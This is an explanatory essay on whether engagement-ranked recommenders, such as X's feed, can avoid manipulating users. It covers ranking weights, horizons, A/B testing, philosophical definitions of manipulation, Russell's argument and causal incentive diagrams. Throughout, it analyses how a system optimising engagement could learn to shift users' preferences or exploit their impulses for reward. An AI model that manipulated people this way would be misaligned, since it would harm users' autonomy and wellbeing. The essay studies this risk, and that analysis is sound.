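# Can systems that optimise clicks and other engagement be designed not to manipulate their users?

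## How a feed is ranked by predicted engagement

A recommender is software that selects and orders the items each user of a service sees, such as the posts in a social feed, the next video or the products on a shop's front page. Most large recommenders rank items by predicted engagement. Engagement is behaviour that a company can count, such as clicks, viewing time, comments or return visits. The quantity that the company trains or tunes its recommender to maximise is the system's objective. What people see can change what they want and believe, so a system with an engagement objective could, at least in principle, score higher by changing its users than by finding them things they already like. This risk depends heavily on what exactly the system predicts and over how long a period it adds up the results, so a designer who wants to rule it out has to start with those details.

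The counts used to rank feeds have changed over time. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe the consumer recommenders of the mid-2000s as built mainly to return items related to what a user had searched for or bought. YouTube's main signal was click-through rate, the share of displayed items that users click. Misleading thumbnails score well on that measure because viewers click before they find out what the video is. Around 2011–2012 YouTube moved to watch time and session length. Gamba and colleagues report two explanations for the move. Watch time is a better sign that viewers found a video worth finishing, and longer sessions hold more advertising. Both can be true, but the first suggests that the change served viewers and the second that it served YouTube. The large platforms have since converged on mixtures of signals such as dwell time (how long a user pauses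 on an item), completion, shares and comments, and they occasionally adjust the mixture, as Facebook did in 2018.

### From request to feed

X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest case to study because it published much of its ranking code in 2023 and has published newer versions since. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan concluded that the 2023 system predicted engagement in the same way as most major platforms. Its ranking steps therefore carry over to other services fairly well, even if the numbers don't.

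When a user opened the "For You" feed in 2023, the system first gathered about 1,500 candidate posts from a pool of hundreds of millions, according to Twitter. On average, half came from accounts the user followed. The system found the rest, from accounts the user didn't follow, partly by looking at what similar users had engaged with and partly through embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place users and posts with similar interests near each other. This first selection is crude because no platform can run its best model over its whole catalogue for every request.

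The better model then evaluates each candidate. Twitter's was a neural network with about 48 million parameters. It used thousands of facts about the user, the author and the post to estimate ten probabilities for each post, including the chances that the user would like it, reply to it or retweet it. The system combined these probabilities into one score, sorted the posts by score, applied filters and rules (for instance, to stop one author filling the screen) and mixed in advertisements. Twitter ran this sequence about five billion times a day, in under a second and a half on average.

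The step that matters most for the question of manipulation comes next, when the service logs what the user did with the displayed posts and uses the log as training data. A post becomes an example of a reply if the user replied to it, and of no reply if the user scrolled past. Twitter continuously retrained its network on these records, so users' reactions affected its later predictions.

### The score and a worked example

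The combining step is a weighted sum:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here each p is the predicted probability that this user takes a given action on this post, and each w is the weight of that action. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes predicting actions, a forecasting task that improves with more data, from choosing their weights, a judgment that people at the company make and that data cannot settle.

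The weights Twitter published in 2023, now out of date, were 0.5 for a like, 1.0 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. (Twitter edited the file within days. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (Messing, 2023) gives a reply the weight of 27 retweets, presumably based on the first version.) Suppose two posts compete for the top of one user's feed. Post A is a friend's photographs of a restored steam engine, and Post B is a stranger's jibe about the user's town. The example below uses Twitter's weights with invented probabilities.

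| Action | Weight | A: probability | A: contribution | B: probability | B: contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 3% | 0.015 |
| Retweet | 1.0 | 2% | 0.020 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.5% | 0.068 | 4% | 0.540 |
| Score | | | 0.188 | | 0.565 |

B scores three times as high as A, even though the user is almost seven times as likely to like A. One extra percentage point of reply probability adds as much to the score as 27 points of like probability. The formula has no term for whether the reply is friendly.

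Twitter's ranking also penalised posts for predicted negative reactions. *Twitter Ranking Factors & Process 2023* (ideasmarkit, 2023) reproduces the list of weights from the release, which includes −74 for negative feedback, such as tapping "not interested", and −369 for reporting a post. If the model gives B a half-percent chance of negative feedback and A none, B loses 0.37 and ends at 0.195, just above A. At one percent, B drops below zero. The penalty is strong, but it works only for users who give such feedback. If someone replies to the jibe and never taps "not interested", their record raises the next jibe's ranking.

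The weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will take each action, not the post's running totals of those actions. After X published new weights in August 2026, some people claimed that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of the August code, explains that this is wrong because the weights don't apply to likes and reports already made. Rare actions need large weights to have a noticeable effect on the score. This partly justifies a high weight on replies too, though in the example replies are rare for both posts and still decide the order.

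X has since replaced most of the system around the formula but kept the formula itself. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that the ranking model in the 2025 code predicts 15 kinds of engagement. It also found 30 weights, all of which default to zero in the public files because X sets the real values elsewhere. In January 2026 X released a version built around a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from its Grok language model. The description that X (2026) published with the May update gives the same formula, a sum of weights times probabilities, but omits the weights' values. Social Media Today lists the values that came out in August as 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, 4 for following the author, 1 for a repost, 0.5 for a like, −43 for "not interested" and −234 for a report. With these weights Post A scores 0.145 and Post B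 0.225, so B still wins, but by a smaller margin. All of this assumes that X runs the published settings, which Bekavac and Mayer note outsiders cannot confirm.

There is some evidence that the reply effect occurs in practice. Ziv Epstein and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024 and compared the posts with the values those users had stated in a survey. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to be amplified than posts in line with them. The researchers saw the mismatch in users' replies, which made up only 6.8% of interactions. The study is observational, so it can't show by itself that the reply weight was the cause. But X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, largely conceded the point in a response published in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off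 Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He said the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to users seeing ragebait (posts written to provoke anger). He also said the fix was a "15x boost" to the reply predictor for friends' posts, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The August code adds a bonus of 15 to the base weight of 5 for original posts between people who follow each other. The total is four times the normal weight, so "15x" was probably a loose description of the bonus.

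Li and Gao instead interpret replies as a sign of thought. In their data from the 2024 US election, replies made up 33% of the engagement on tweets linking to low-credibility sources and 46% on tweets linking to reputable ones, when total engagement was equal. When they halved the weight given to replies in a simulation of the 2023 system, the low-credibility tweets did not fall in the ranking. Giving replies less weight might therefore spare users some provocation without reducing misinformation, and might even help it spread. People can take the same action for different reasons, but the system gives that action a single weight.

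### Short and long horizons

The score in the example predicts one user's immediate response to one post. A recommender that picks each item only for the immediate response is called a short-horizon recommender. It can still change people, as any series of posts might, but it doesn't count that change in a post's favour when choosing what to show.

A long-horizon recommender maximises engagement summed over many future steps:

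r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the engagement from the item on display now, r₁ the engagement from the next one, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. Designers usually build such systems with reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program learns by trial which actions lead to the most reward in total. The action here is showing an item, the reward is the engagement that follows, and the state is whatever the system has recorded about the user so far. For each pairing of state and item the program keeps an estimate of its value, equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state the user is likely to be in afterwards. With each new record it corrects the estimate. An item that leads to a lucrative state thus earns credit for what happens later, even if it does poorly today.

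Take two videos, and set γ to 1 to keep the sums simple. The first brings 0.10 units of engagement now and leaves the user as before, good for another 0.10 at each of the next ten steps, 1.10 in all. The second brings only 0.06 now, but afterwards the user engages at 0.12 per step, which comes to 1.26. A short-horizon recommender shows the first video and a long-horizon one shows the second. Why did the user become more engaged? Perhaps the second video was a beginner's chess lesson that opened up a new hobby. Perhaps it was a health scare that left the user checking for updates every evening. The total is 1.26 either way. (The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that even plain click optimisation changes users.)

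In practice, short-horizon and long-horizon designs overlap. X's August weights give 4 points to the predicted chance that the user follows the author, and a follow matters mostly for what the user will see and do later. By rewarding actions with lasting consequences, a designer can make a short-horizon score take a little account of the long term.

### How A/B tests choose the version that stays

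Companies mostly decide by experiment whether a reply should count 13.5 or 5. In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns users to the current version or a changed one, runs both for days or weeks, and compares the groups on the measures it cares about. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce comes from the change. Bekavac and Mayer note that X's code allows the weights and switches to take different values in different experiment groups.

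*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on about 8.6 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. All of the researchers were Netflix employees at the time. One group of subscribers kept a frozen copy of the recommender, while the other got every improvement Netflix released. Netflix had also tested each improvement separately. The updated version raised total viewing and the share of plays that came from recommendations.

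The company can choose whatever measures it likes, and its aims enter through that choice. Messing found that Twitter's 2023 code fed statistics about Elon Musk's own experience on the site into its experimentation platform, which Twitter had historically used to decide what to release. Viewing time and return visits are more common measures, and selecting for them can undermine an attempt to stay safe by building only short-horizon models. Suppose a company tries fifty variants of a short-horizon ranker over a year and keeps those that bring people back more often. None of the models computes anything about next month, but the process as a whole still selects for effects that take weeks to appear. The test would not distinguish a variant that brought users back by making them more anxious from one that did so by serving them better.

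### The feedback loop

A recommender's training records come from people using a feed it has already arranged. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) reports that Twitter trained its ranking models on data from users with a ranked feed and excluded the experiment's control group, whose feeds it did not rank this way. Engineers did routinely check the models' predictions against the control group, which gave them some evidence from feeds the models had not arranged. But a recommender generally has no record of how a user would have reacted to a post it never displayed.

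The best-known result is popularity bias. A popular title gets more plays, so the system has more data on it and predicts its audience better. When the system has little data on a lesser-known title, it recommends the popular one instead, which then gets still more plays. This effect need not keep growing. In the Netflix experiment, the improved recommender shifted viewing from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles, apparently because it made better use of the same data.

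With Post B, the user's behaviour is part of the feedback loop. The user answers the jibe, and the log records a reply. After retraining, the model's predicted chance of a reply to the next such jibe rises from 4% to 6%, which raises the reply term under the 2023 weights from 0.54 to 0.81. More jibes reach the top of the feed, and the user answers more of them. After a month the predictions are excellent, but the log would look the same whether the user had always enjoyed arguing or a month of jibes had made them more quarrelsome. In the second case, the model would be accurately predicting behaviour that it had helped to cause.

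A short-horizon ranker can produce the second case by accident, but if quarrelsome users engage more, a long-horizon ranker can learn to produce it, because the extra engagement counts towards the sum it maximises. Can a designer write an objective under which manipulating users never raises the system's score, and would the company that owns the system use it?

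## Deciding which kinds of influence count as manipulation

To write an objective that excludes manipulation, a designer must first decide what manipulation is. "Any influence on the user" is too broad, because every recommender influences people. Something has to be at the top of the feed, and it gets more attention than what is below it. A recommender can still manipulate people through the order it chooses, although some people argue that it can't because some order is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) answers a similar defence of nudges, which are small changes to the way options are presented that steer people's choices. It gives the example of a man on a packed underground train who can't help bumping into other passengers, but isn't thereby entitled to bump a rival for the job he wants out of the door just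 as it closes.

The entry also separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of when manipulation is wrong. Philosophers don't agree on the answer to either, and legal definitions differ from theirs. The distinction matters here because some definitions count a lot of harmless activity as manipulation.

### Hidden influence and careless influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) give an especially influential definition for online services in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. They argue that manipulating people means influencing their decisions intentionally and covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if people aren't conscious of it and couldn't easily discover it if they tried. A doctor's advertisement on a health website is unlikely to manipulate anyone. A psychiatrist's advertisement would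 be more likely to if it were shown only to people the advertiser suspected were depressed, at the hours when they probably felt worst.

Manipulation is hidden, whereas people usually notice persuasion, which offers them reasons, and coercion, which leaves them only one reasonable option. Deception counts as manipulation because planting a false belief is one way to influence someone covertly. For Susser and colleagues, the basic harm is to autonomy, roughly the capacity to decide for reasons that one recognises and endorses as one's own. Secretly steering someone towards a better diet therefore harms them in one respect, even if the benefit is worth it. Klenk and Hancock (2019) disagree in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, arguing that a manipulated person can still be fully autonomous. Anyone who claims that a manipulative service reduces its users' autonomy therefore needs evidence of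 the loss.

The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, rejects the idea that manipulation must be hidden, because people often manipulate each other in plain view. In one of his examples, borrowed from Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. The guilt trip is obvious, but she cancels anyway. Klenk also finds it odd that, if manipulation must be hidden, a car salesman's trick stops being manipulation once the buyer sees through it, though the salesman has done nothing differently. Susser and colleagues can reply that the failed trick is attempted manipulation, which a designer can still prohibit. The guilt trip is harder for them to explain because it is open and still works.

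Klenk's own definition is about how the manipulator chooses a method. M aims to manipulate S exactly when both of these conditions hold:

- M uses some method to get S to do, think or feel something.
- M disregards whether the method reveals to S any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

The test is whether M, the one doing the influencing, would have used the same method even if it had revealed no reasons. By this test, a politician who gives sound arguments only because they win votes is manipulating the voters. Klenk later replaced "carelessness" with "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), because many manipulators are very careful.

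Klenk accepts that his definition covers a lot, including much ordinary selling, and he doesn't treat "manipulative" as a synonym for "wrong". But if the definition is so broad that almost every engagement-ranked feed manipulates almost everyone, it gives designers little help in telling a better feed from a worse one.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four features that definitions of manipulation draw on, and discusses how one might measure each, without choosing a single definition.

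A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases the reward it receives in training. Engineers can look for incentives by drawing a diagram of causes and effects. If a path runs from the system's actions through the user's state of mind to the reward, the system has an incentive to change that state of mind. This doesn't prove manipulation, because the system may never learn the behaviour that would increase its reward. Manipulation also doesn't strictly require an incentive, since a system with random settings could manipulate someone by chance.

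The condition about intent excludes accidents. Without it, if a recommender trying random actions during training once did something covert, harmful and well rewarded, that would count as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. They don't claim that the system has a mind.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues call influence persuasion if people know about it and meaningfully accept it, and coercion if they know about it but don't accept it.

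Harm is the hardest mark of manipulation to define. One proposal is that an action harms people if they would have been better off overall without it, which requires estimating what would have happened otherwise. But leaving harm out makes the definition of manipulation too broad. It could then include a program that orders mathematics exercises to help students learn, because the program has an incentive to change what they believe.

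### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

Susser and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if it is intentional, but a ranking model is a set of numbers that produces a score, so it is unclear whose intention would count. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, considers whether the company, its employees or the algorithm could have the intention. Philosophers dispute whether companies have intentions, and a company's carefully controlled statements are poor evidence of them. Google's advice to app developers on maximising revenue, for example, doesn't reveal what kinds of influence Google means to use. Perhaps no employee foresaw the result, in which case none intended it. The claim that the algorithm has mental states is too controversial to support a case against a company.

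Graff therefore asks whether the feed's influence is wrong, rather than whether it is manipulative. In his view, an influence is wrong if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained, at least when nothing outweighs the wrong. He compares this to negligence. If a building collapses on its tenants because the housing company neglected it, the company is at fault whatever it intended.

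Others answer that machines can manipulate. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a blog post based on a paper by Pepp and colleagues, describes a hypothetical Instagram engineer who builds a system to find videos and advertisements that will interest people. After some training, the system shows extremist propaganda alongside advertisements for guns, because both sympathisers and horrified viewers keep watching. The engineer did not foresee this, but it still seems wrong to conclude that nothing manipulated the viewers.

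But removing intention from the definition altogether makes it too broad. Suppose Daniel, three months sober, sees a stranger who looks like his former partner and suddenly has a strong desire to get drunk. The stranger hasn't manipulated him. Pepp and colleagues therefore count an influence that bypasses someone's rational decision-making as manipulation only if its tendency to do so helps explain why it is there. The effect on Daniel doesn't explain why the stranger looks the way he does, whereas the system selects the propaganda partly because of its effect on viewers. Klenk's later work similarly replaces intention with function. A recommender can have the function of keeping people engaged even if nobody intended every way in which it does so.

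Graff objects that usually nobody can explain why a large neural network produced a given output. Without explaining any single ranking, though, a designer can still know that training and A/B tests kept the settings that raised engagement. Graff's objection is stronger when the designer has to show that engagement rose because the feed bypassed people's judgement rather than because it served them well, which is much harder.

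Engineers may also become able to test for intent. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) formally define intention and use the definition to infer the intentions of reinforcement learning agents and language models from their behaviour.

The two sides agree more about responsibility than about how to use the word "manipulation". Both Graff and the Cardiff post expect companies to take precautions, and Carroll and colleagues insist that a system's "intent" doesn't excuse its designers. Someone building a feed should use a definition that doesn't depend on human intention. Otherwise the system could do everything its designer hoped to prevent and still not count as manipulative, because nobody intended it.

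### Four effects that can produce the same click

A click can follow from at least four different effects on a user, and the log often looks the same for all of them.

A feed may satisfy a want the user already has, as when a steam enthusiast sees a friend's photographs of a restored engine. It may exploit an impulse the user regrets, as when someone who dislikes online arguments answers a jibe about their town and an hour later wishes they hadn't. The user's preferences haven't changed, but the feed has led the user to act against them. A feed may also plant a false belief. A video persuades a viewer that a common food is poisonous, and the viewer keeps returning for updates. The viewer still wants to stay healthy but is now acting on bad information. Finally, a feed may change what the user wants, which is called a preference shift. For example, a beginner's lesson can leave someone with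 a lasting wish to play chess.

In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, the philosopher Robert Noggle defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into a person's mental states or processes. The poisonous-food video clearly fits this definition. The regretted reply fits too, because Noggle, as Graff describes his view, counts inducing weakness of will as manipulation. A new love of chess is harder to classify because it isn't obviously a mistake.

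A company can check people's beliefs against the facts and ask them which clicks they regret. Both checks may miss a successful shift in preferences, because people who have come to want what the feed supplies will probably say they are satisfied. A new taste also takes longer to increase engagement than a misleading thumbnail or a tempting jibe.

### Would users stand by what they have come to want?

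Many philosophers judge desires by reflective endorsement, that is, by whether the person would stand by them after thinking them over. The idea draws on Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, and second-order desires, such as wanting not to want one. Smokers who light up while wishing they didn't want to are acting on a desire they don't endorse.

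*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) applies this distinction to recommenders. One of Brown's examples is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and deep down wants to paint. She wants to be a lawyer enough to turn up every day, but she doesn't endorse that desire. Brown argues that feeds frustrate people's second-order desires because they learn from behavioural signals that carry little information about them. A recommender with data only on the lawyer's working hours would offer her more law. Susser and colleagues require only that people could in principle reflect on their motives and endorse them, not that they deliberate about every click.

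A feed can also change the desires by which a user judges her other desires. Graff raises this problem for Frankfurt's approach: all of someone's desires may agree with one another because the same manipulation or oppressive upbringing produced them. A standard example is the "deferential wife", who willingly puts her husband's wishes first because her upbringing taught her to. Similarly, a user whom a feed has made angrier may come to think that anger is the only decent response to the news, a view she would have rejected a few months earlier.

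Philosophers have proposed two kinds of further condition for a desire to count as autonomous. One limits which desires can qualify, ruling out, for example, a wish to sell oneself into slavery. The other requires that the desire was formed through an acceptable process. A company would struggle to justify ruling on which desires its users may have, so the process is more practical to examine. The company could tell people how the service had encouraged the new desire and what the company gained, then ask whether they still stood by it. The answers would still come from people the service had changed, but this test is harder to pass than an ordinary satisfaction survey.

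### Four hard cases

Suppose a music service's long-horizon recommender learns that jazz fans are less likely to cancel. Over several months it slips accessible jazz tracks into one listener's playlists, until she loves jazz and is glad that she does. The influence was hidden, so under Susser and colleagues' definition it was manipulation if it also exploited a weakness. That depends on whether growing fond of music through repeated listening is a weakness or simply how people acquire tastes. Her being glad doesn't settle the question, because for them the harm lies in the process. Under Klenk's definition, the service is manipulative if it would have chosen the tracks whether or not they helped her hear what is good about jazz. This is a little strange, since listening to jazz is about the best way to learn what is good about it.

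A playlist that changes a listener's tastes seems less manipulative if she asked for it. Carroll and colleagues note that people can meaningfully consent to influence, for example by asking a recommender to help them learn more mathematics. Brown would see some good even in a playlist she didn't ask for, because recommendations can prompt people to question who they are and learn about themselves. He wants users to be able to control recommendations and see the reasons for them. Without those reasons, the listener might believe she had always liked jazz when the service had steered her towards it so that she would renew her subscription.

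The angry feed is based on Klenk's example of Marianne, a moderate Republican. She believes that Twitter's algorithm favours emotionally provocative posts, and she knows that the radicals she follows want to provoke her. She still becomes more resentful of the media and the Left. Suppose she also starts opening the app more often. Under Susser and colleagues' definition, the feed may not count as manipulating Marianne, because she understands much of what is happening, but may count as manipulating a neighbour who has never thought about the algorithm, which is awkward for a designer because both people use the same software.

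Carroll and colleagues' categories would also class the influence on Marianne as coercion, because she knows about it and doesn't accept it. That is an odd result, since she can close the app whenever she likes. One reply is that the influence may still be covert, because she knows only the general pattern and can't tell which posts the system chose for their effect on her. Carroll and colleagues doubt that one standard for how much a user must know will suit every context. Whether the feed harmed Marianne is disputed too, since someone who shares her new resentment might think it had helped her see the truth.

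Autoplay can keep a viewer up until 2 a.m. without any such change of mind. He means to be asleep by midnight, but each episode starts automatically unless he presses a button within ten seconds. He can see the countdown, so on a plain reading of Susser and colleagues' definition this isn't manipulation. Yet they consider it plausibly manipulative for a cafeteria to put healthier food at eye level, in plain view, because the arrangement exploits a bias without people noticing. By the same reasoning, autoplay might count as manipulative because it exploits people's tendency to accept defaults. Reflective endorsement gives a clearer answer, because the viewer wanted to sleep and regrets the last two episodes the next morning. His preferences never changed, so a designer who guarded only against preference shifts would miss the problem.

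Headspace, a health app, sends users messages encouraging them to pause and be mindful. Suppose users have agreed to the messages and know what they are for. The influence isn't hidden, and by Carroll and colleagues' standard it is ordinary persuasion. Klenk would still ask why the company chose the messages. They are manipulative if the company would have sent them to raise engagement even if they gave users no reason to be mindful. (Klenk's manuscript states the reverse here, but his definition allows only this reading.) Two identical notifications could therefore be judged differently. A team might also introduce reminders to help people and later keep them because an A/B test showed more return visits.

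The table assumes that the companies know about and want these effects, so none of the verdicts is due to a lack of intention. Most of the verdicts come from applying the definitions to cases that the definitions' proponents haven't discussed.

| Account | Jazz service | Angrier, more loyal user | Autoplay at 2 a.m. | Open health app |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Susser and colleagues: hidden influence that exploits a weakness | Only if acquiring a taste this way is a weakness | Yes, unless the user understands it | Unclear: visible, but relies on a bias | No |
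| Klenk: indifference to the user's reasons | Yes, if chosen only for retention | Yes | Yes, if chosen only for viewing time | Only if chosen for engagement regardless of reasons |
| Carroll and colleagues: four marks | Incentive, intent, covertness; no clear harm | Incentive, intent; partial covertness; disputed harm | Incentive, intent, harm; little covertness | Possible incentive and intent; no covertness or clear harm |
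| Cardiff University: bypasses judgement, and is there partly for that reason | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Graff: predictable, avoidable risk to autonomy (whether or not it is "manipulation") | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Reflective endorsement | Passes | Depends on when one asks | Fails | Passes |

The accounts disagree partly because they rely on different facts. Susser and colleagues' account depends on what the user understands, Klenk's on why the company chose a method, and the reflective endorsement account on what the user thinks afterwards. A designer who adopts one account will tend to collect only the kind of evidence it requires.

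### What a designer can measure

Engineers can measure several parts of these definitions. They can check whether the objective gives the system an incentive to change the user. To look for intent, they can run a simulation, change how the system's actions affect people, and see whether the system adapts to preserve its influence. They can test what users believe about a topic before and after a month of recommendations. For autoplay, they can ask viewers the next morning whether they are glad they stayed up.

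Covertness is harder to measure. Carroll and colleagues warn that people may be mistaken about how a system works, and that asking them whether it changed their behaviour may prompt them to say yes. A designer could instead test how well people predict what the system will do, though this measures their understanding only indirectly. Klenk suggests comparing the method a designer chose with the one they would have chosen to reveal reasons to users. For a notification, that means writing the most informative version and checking whether the company would still use it if it brought fewer people back.

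Someone has to decide which changes are acceptable, because no measurement can settle that. This includes deciding how much users must understand, whether a taste in music deserves less protection than a political opinion, and whether Marianne's answer in January counts for more than her answer in June. Treating all intentional influence as manipulation would avoid most of these choices, but it would also rule out the mathematics program. Asking users what influence they want helps, but a company that earns money from late-night viewing has a conflict of interest when users ask for less of it.

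A designer can still write separate rules for different effects on users. A video service might allow its recommender to introduce people to new kinds of music, forbid it to gain engagement from false beliefs about health, and switch off autoplay for anyone who has set a bedtime. Each rule contains a value judgement that the designer can state and other people can dispute. Whether the system's objective rewards breaking the rules is a technical question.

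## Checking whether the objective rewards changing the user

The best-known argument that an engagement objective rewards changing people comes from Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell considers a social media algorithm that maximises click-through. He thinks a better solution than finding items the user already likes is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", because the company can then show the user items they are likely to click. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

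### Russell's argument, premise by premise

The argument needs five premises:

1. The system maximises clicks.
2. What the system displays can change what users want.
3. The system gets more clicks from more predictable users.
4. People with extreme political views are more predictable.
5. The system can learn which displays will make users more predictable later, and it scores higher by choosing them.

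Premise 1 is roughly true of both short-horizon and long-horizon recommenders, though most companies now maximise a mixture of actions. Premise 2 is about people, so it doesn't depend on the horizon.

Premise 3 needs some repair, because someone who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable and earns the company nothing. It helps the system to know which items a person will click. Suppose two readers each click on half of all articles. One clicks on every left-wing article and no others, while the other follows whims that leave no trace in the data. A good recommender can get a click from the first reader nearly every time, but from the second only half the time. *Performative Prediction* (2023) expresses the general point by splitting a new model's prediction error into two parts:

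error after deployment = error on current behaviour + (error on changed behaviour − error on current behaviour)

"Changed behaviour" means what people do once the new model is running. A company can reduce the first term by learning what people want, and the term in brackets by steering people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. The equation is true by definition, so it doesn't show how much a company steers people.

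Premise 4 is an empirical claim about politics, and the argument could hold without it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two other reasons why some preferences are easier to satisfy. The service may have more content for them, or people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. A system could therefore gain engagement by turning casual viewers into football obsessives, without affecting anyone's politics.

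Premise 5 is the one that requires a long horizon, because a recommender with a short horizon gives a post no credit for making someone more predictable next month. Russell's argument therefore applies less well to a plain click-maximiser than his wording suggests, unless something outside the ranking model selects for later effects.

The argument fits long-horizon recommenders much better, and companies have used those on real users. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live tests of a reinforcement learning recommender at YouTube that changed watch time by less than one percent. These tests changed components of YouTube's recommender rather than replacing the whole system, and each improved version became the control for the next test. We also can't tell from a gain in watch time whether the system found better videos or made viewers easier to please.

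### The 2021 request for evidence

In the forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) quoted Russell's passage and asked whether anyone could support it. zdgroff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell describes, but doubted that existing systems did, because modifying people is hard and any gain in predictability might be lost in the noise. zdgroff also thought that this gain would probably be small compared with the gain from showing people what they already want to click on. The post distinguished changing preferences from giving information. If YouTube introduces someone to a channel and they watch all of it, they may have wanted something like it all along.

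Nobody who replied produced direct evidence. One person pointed out that Facebook had experimented with deep reinforcement learning for its notifications, but couldn't tell whether a short-horizon method would have done as well. Another, reallyeli, offered the simpler explanation that feeds show extreme content because people click on it now. People may become more extreme as a result and then click on more of it, without the algorithm having been selected to change them.

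Reallyeli also suggested telling the two explanations apart by giving the algorithm a choice between an item that people are likely to click and one that they are less likely to click but that polarises those who do. If it picks the second, immediate clicks can't be the reason. A related test is to ask whether training would have produced the same system if extreme content had no effect on people's views. Both ideas reappear below in experiments on simulated users.

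Asked in a World Economic Forum interview how AI drives polarisation, Russell answered that "we actually don't know", because the social media companies keep the facts to themselves.

### Drawing the diagram

A designer can check premise 5 for a particular system without waiting for the companies' data. The usual tool is the cause-and-effect diagram mentioned earlier, called a causal influence diagram. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, apply it to a recommender that chooses a series of posts to get clicks. There are three parts to draw: the decision (which posts to display), the reward (clicks) and the state of the user (their opinions). An arrow means that one thing affects another. Two routes lead from the decision to the reward:

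- posts displayed → clicks
- posts displayed → user's later opinions → clicks

A recommender can get clicks by choosing posts that suit the user as they are, which is what the designer wants, or by showing posts that change the user's opinions in ways that lead to more clicks. Everitt and colleagues suggest, for example, that a recommender might get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, if emotional users are easier to predict.

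The system has an *instrumental control incentive* over the user's opinions if it gains by controlling them as a means to its reward. To define this exactly, let U be the reward and X the variable in question, here the user's opinions. Let X_d be the value that X would have taken if the system had made some other decision d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy (a policy is a rule for deciding what to display),

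E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U]

for some d. On the left-hand side, the system still displays the posts it actually chose, but the user has the opinions that the other posts would have produced. If the expected number of clicks is different, some of the system's clicks depend on its effect on opinions.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if it contains a path from the decision through X to the reward. Without such a path, there is no incentive, whatever the numbers are. A path shows only that some set of numbers would create an incentive, and the numbers for a real system may not.

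### A worked example with two topics

Suppose a recommender can show a user Topic A or Topic B. The user clicks on A with probability 0.5 every time. They click on B with probability 0.3 the first time they see it, but that showing gives them a taste for it, and they click on it with probability 0.8 from then on.

Over ten steps, showing A every time gives 10 × 0.5 = 5.0 expected clicks, while showing B every time gives 0.3 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.5. A recommender that maximises expected clicks over all ten steps therefore shows B, which changes the user.

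We can apply the definition by treating the whole ten-step plan as one decision. The best plan is to show B at every step, which gets 7.5 clicks. If the system still showed B at every step, but the user's interest in B were what it would have been had the system shown A throughout, their click probability would never rise above 0.3 and the total would fall to 3.0. Because the totals differ, the system has an instrumental control incentive over the user's interest in B, and 4.5 of its 7.5 clicks depend on changing that interest.

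If the company scores each choice only on the click that immediately follows, A scores higher, 0.5 to 0.3. Showing B would still change the user just as much, so the arrow from the display to the user's later interest remains. But no arrow leads from that later interest to the score for the current choice, so the path is broken.

With an unlimited horizon and a discount factor γ, A is worth 0.5/(1 − γ) and B is worth 0.3 + 0.8γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying both by (1 − γ) gives 0.5 for A and 0.3 + 0.5γ for B, so B is worth more when γ is above 0.4.

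| How the company scores the choice | Always A | Always B | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next click only | 0.50 | 0.30 | A |
| Two steps, no discounting | 1.00 | 1.10 | B |
| Ten steps, no discounting | 5.00 | 7.50 | B |
| Unlimited, γ = 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.64 | A |
| Unlimited, γ = 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.83 | Tie |
| Unlimited, γ = 0.9 | 5.00 | 7.50 | B |

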